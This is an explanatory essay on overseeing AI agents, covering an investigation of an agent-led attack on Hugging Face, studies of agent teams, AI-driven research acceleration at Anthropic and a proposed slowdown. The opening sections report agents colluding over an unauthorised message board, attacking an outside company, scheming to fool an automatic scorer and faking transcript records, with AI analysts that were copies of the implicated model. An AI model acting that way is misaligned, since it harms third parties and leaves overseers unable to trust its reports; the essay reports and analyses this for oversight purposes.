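Once people knew which agents to examine, they could explain most of what had happened. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, with access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. One person would need about 105 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and more than 60 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading,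 using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

With this help, they worked out the order of events, who had coordinated the work, and why agents had joined in. The agents gave reasons that were easy to understand. They wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already using the message board soon took part.

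One agent became a leading coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This resembles the willingness to sacrifice that Shulman expected of a superorganism. But, as Hanson might have predicted, the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, though it did not test this.

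The agents' large joint effort was partly a mistake. They already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they made elaborate plans to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and a person who knew how the test worked could have told the agents that their plans were unnecessary.

Other parts of the record were harder to interpret. The agents wrote many messages in dense shorthand that made little sense without the surrounding discussion. The investigators thought one common term meant a project stage until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

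The records were also incomplete, and agents had tampered with some of them. METR estimates it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts contained actions or results that agents had faked. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better fakes it had missed.

Relying on AI to read the transcripts created further problems. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The AI analysts often took the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so the investigators worried that the summaries were too charitable. The analysts also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators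 to check thoroughly.

The analysts were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of them lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But without AI, the investigators could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but at first could not tell which model was behind them. It could see what the agents had done inside its systems, but their reasons were in transcripts that only OpenAI held.

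Some of the evidence was much older than the attack. When OpenAI reviewed reasoning that models had written during training, it found that cheating had become more common and unauthorised messages between agents more serious. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. The models had often described what they were doing in plain words that a person could have understood at the time if shown them, but OpenAI did not find the pattern until after the attack, when it used AI to search millions of runs.

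Investigators may not always be able to reconstruct what happened. The agents in this incident tried to deceive an automatic scorer but showed little sign of trying to deceive people, so they left much of their reasoning in the open. In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators said they had mapped out the overall story but expected such incidents to become harder to understand.

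## Whether speed and numbers turn into a higher kind of ability

Given time, investigators could explain most of what the agents in the Hugging Face attack did and why. Overseers can count on such explanations only while the no-leap assumption holds, and it might not hold for long. A large enough group of experts might produce ideas that none of its members could follow, or build a more capable AI that could produce them. Individual models may also have already surpassed the best human experts.

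### What a crowd adds to its best members

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's leading chess player, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

In 1999 one exceptional chess player, Garry Kasparov, narrowly beat a crowd that voted on its moves. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game, and during part of it many commentators thought the crowd's position was at least as good as his. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. The organisers of the 1999 game gave the crowd more help. Official analysts had 12 hours to study each of Kasparov's moves and recommend a reply, and the voters then had 18 hours to discuss the recommendations.

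One of the analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a record of the lines of play people had suggested and the refutations others had found, so that members didn't repeat each other's work. She also found the crowd's tenth move, which nobody had played in a recorded game and made the position far more complicated. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

The crowd therefore played much better than its average member, but its best ideas came from individuals. With more players, it made more suggestions and found more of the mistakes in them. The crowd also had help from Russian grandmasters and chess programs, so the game does not show what thousands of ordinary players could do by themselves. A million copies of one model might gain less from numbers, because they would tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

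Krush had to explain a move well enough to win a vote, and anyone watching could read her explanation. When a group works this way, an overseer can follow its reasoning. Agents that coordinate in private shorthand would not leave such a useful record.

A very large group may miss an idea that one exceptional person would find. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. But the AI instances Amodei describes would not be average physicists. If each were as able as Einstein, the question would be whether a million of them could produce a theory that a single one could not understand.

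They could easily produce one too large for him to learn in full, just as no engineer knows every part of a modern airliner. But any member who contributed a part would have to understand it. If that member thinks like a human expert, a human expert could follow that part too. Numbers alone would therefore make the work larger and harder to survey, without making any single part incomprehensible.

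### Teams of agents against a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of AI agents does better than one agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others they discussed the task, worked under a lead agent, or did both. The members of each team shared a total computing budget roughly equal to the single agent's.

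The table shows the percentage change in success rate from the single agent to each team. In financial analysis, for example, success rose from 35 percent with one agent to 63 percent with the best type of team, a gain of 81 percent.

| Task | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
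| Running a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because several agents could research different aspects of a company at once, while a single agent had to look at news and then at official filings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team divided these steps among three agents and spent much of its budget on messages between them.

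Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues review also found that teams add less as models improve. If this pattern continues, a country of very able instances would gain less from teamwork than a country of mediocre ones. More capable models still did better on average in every type of team.

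The equal budgets limit what the study can show about a country of geniuses, because a company with spare chips could give every extra agent its own full budget and might then get better results from a larger team. The software and typed-command tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in their results could be due to chance. The researchers could score the results of every task, so none of the tasks could reveal an idea beyond human understanding.

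*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The paper found that when teams of AI agents developed applications, the amount of text each agent processed fell until the team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of their effort. This measures the resources the teams used, and doesn't tell us whether the larger teams wrote better software.

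If teams of about eight are best for much of their work, Amodei's 50 million geniuses would form around six million teams. Overseers would have an enormous amount of work to review, most of it no more profound than what eight experts could produce. Some tasks suit much larger groups, though, and the attack on Hugging Face may have been one of them.

### Building a higher kind of mind

Even if a large AI workforce never has an idea beyond human understanding, it might build an AI that does. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's argument that all three forms of superintelligence have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually build the others. Fast or numerous minds could do the research to design a qualitatively better one, and a qualitatively better mind could design faster hardware or copy itself.

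The workforce could produce a higher kind of ability without having any superhuman ideas. The people who built AlphaZero could not beat it at chess. They understood the training method, and the training produced the skill. AIs with human-level research ability could likewise train systems that surpass them in other fields.

A higher kind of mind would probably come from a training run on many chips, so people would have a chance to notice the run and decide whether to allow it. But even if they understood every line of the training software, they might not be able to predict what the trained system could do.

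Bostrom has good reasons to think that minds better than ours are possible. Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons, and a digital mind can use more of them than would fit in a skull. Developers can also easily edit and copy its software. These advantages show that there is room for improvement, but not whether the improvement would take a year or a century.

It could take a long time if discoveries become harder as a field advances. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes this happening in his field. The first experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, was simple enough that many people could have done it. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking extremely clean sheets of different materials and placing wires on them very precisely. He had done one of the simple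 experiments, but he couldn't do another that simple in the same area.

How much a fast workforce shortens the wait also depends on how much of the research it can speed up. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall effect:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a leap would take human researchers 50 years. If AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, the leap takes about five and a half years. If it does 99 percent of the work that fast, the leap takes about one year. How long the leap takes therefore depends mostly on the part that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments or for people to make decisions.

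Human review is one of the slow parts. Anthropic gave its own code review as an example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company that drops review to go faster loses some oversight and brings a possible leap to a higher kind of ability closer.

### How far AI has sped up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

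Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The index also does not measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without making the company any faster if the other three quarters determined the pace.

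Anthropic also gave figures on its supervision of the agents, which is mostly automatic. One monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person each week. People therefore see at most about one transcript in a million this way, though the employees who direct the agents presumably see more.

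METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on it, using internal data and interviewing about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes its main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

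METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the company's acceleration. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80 percent, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Infobae reports two reasons the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which models may improve more than on other work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the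 pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had little confidence in these estimates. Even if they were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, making 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the overall pace.

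A doubled pace also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation speeds up research enough that the next takes 80 percent as long. The intervals would shrink to 9.6 months, then 7.7, and in theory every later generation would arrive within five years. But if each generation also needs 25 percent more research than the last, the two effects cancel and the interval stays at 12 months. To predict whether progress will accelerate, researchers would need to know how quickly the problems get harder as well as how much AI helps.

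METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed with METR. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

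Others expect that to change soon. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent took only half a year, a short record for such a forecast.

These measurements don't show how close AI is to ideas that experts could not follow, because benchmarks measure progress on tasks that people know how to mark. But a faster pace would shorten the time left. If a leap to such ideas were four years away at the old pace, it would be two years away at double that pace, and between 16 months and about three years away at the speeds in METR's range.

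### Whether single models are already beyond experts

Mathematics is the field in which AI models have come closest to surpassing human experts. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a test of very difficult, research-level problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

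Few mathematicians, if any, could do as well in so many areas. But mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and there is an answer key, so a high score shows great breadth and speed but doesn't show that a model has ideas beyond the reach of every mathematician. The key was also imperfect, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so even specialists can have trouble checking work at this level.

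Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI claims to have solved it, and its 722 manuscripts contain many other claimed solutions. If these solutions hold up, OpenAI's models have found ideas that the mathematicians who worked on the problems missed.

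However, experts can fail to think of an idea and still be able to follow it. The no-leap assumption fails only if top experts can't understand a result even after the AI has explained it.

A proof can be impossible for a person to check in practice without containing any such idea. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Each step was simple, but there were far too many cases for most mathematicians to check by hand.

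Experts can also struggle to judge another person's work. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki published about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, an important claim about whole numbers. Years later, specialists still disagreed about whether the argument worked. So if mathematicians disagreed for years about one of OpenAI's manuscripts, that alone would not show that the model was a higher kind of mind.

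Stronger evidence of a higher kind of ability would be a proof that a computer had verified in Lean but that the best people in the field could not explain, even after years of study with the AI's help. OpenAI's October manuscripts are too recent to judge this way. In chess, where programs have been ahead for longest, grandmasters could still learn at least some of AlphaZero's ideas.

The assumption that AI makes no leap to a higher kind of ability could stop being useful to overseers before it becomes false. This could happen if, for example, specialists need a week to understand a typical new result this year, two months next year and a year after that. The change could also come at different times in different fields. People might notice it late in areas such as business strategy, where no formal proof can show that a baffling plan is sound.

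### Amodei's proposal to gain time

Companies could give overseers more time by improving their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for this slowdown for two reasons. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of models. He also fears that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack, and warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

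His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of cooperation raise legal difficulties. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

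Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to work on alignment. He does not propose to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He compares studying the risks with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

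The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported the idea of a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The governments whose cooperation the plan needs did not support it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Alberto writes that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Next Web reports that Anthropic had said in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change which company was ahead.

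Others objected to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for profit can make the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

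METR's study partly supports this objection. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated how much its progress was accelerating. McCandlish says the study was separate from the work of the evaluators the company has promised, and defends the redactions, arguing that the missing details could help others go faster. METR had the right to tell readers that important evidence was missing, but it could not make Anthropic slow down. Evaluators with better access couldn't either, unless a government or a binding agreement gave them that power.

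Extra time would help only if companies used it to improve safety. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Mint. Business Today reports that the company considers this estimate conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

A limit on how fast models improve would also let companies run more copies of their existing models. With more copies running, experts could still understand any piece of the agents' work, but they would see a smaller share of it.
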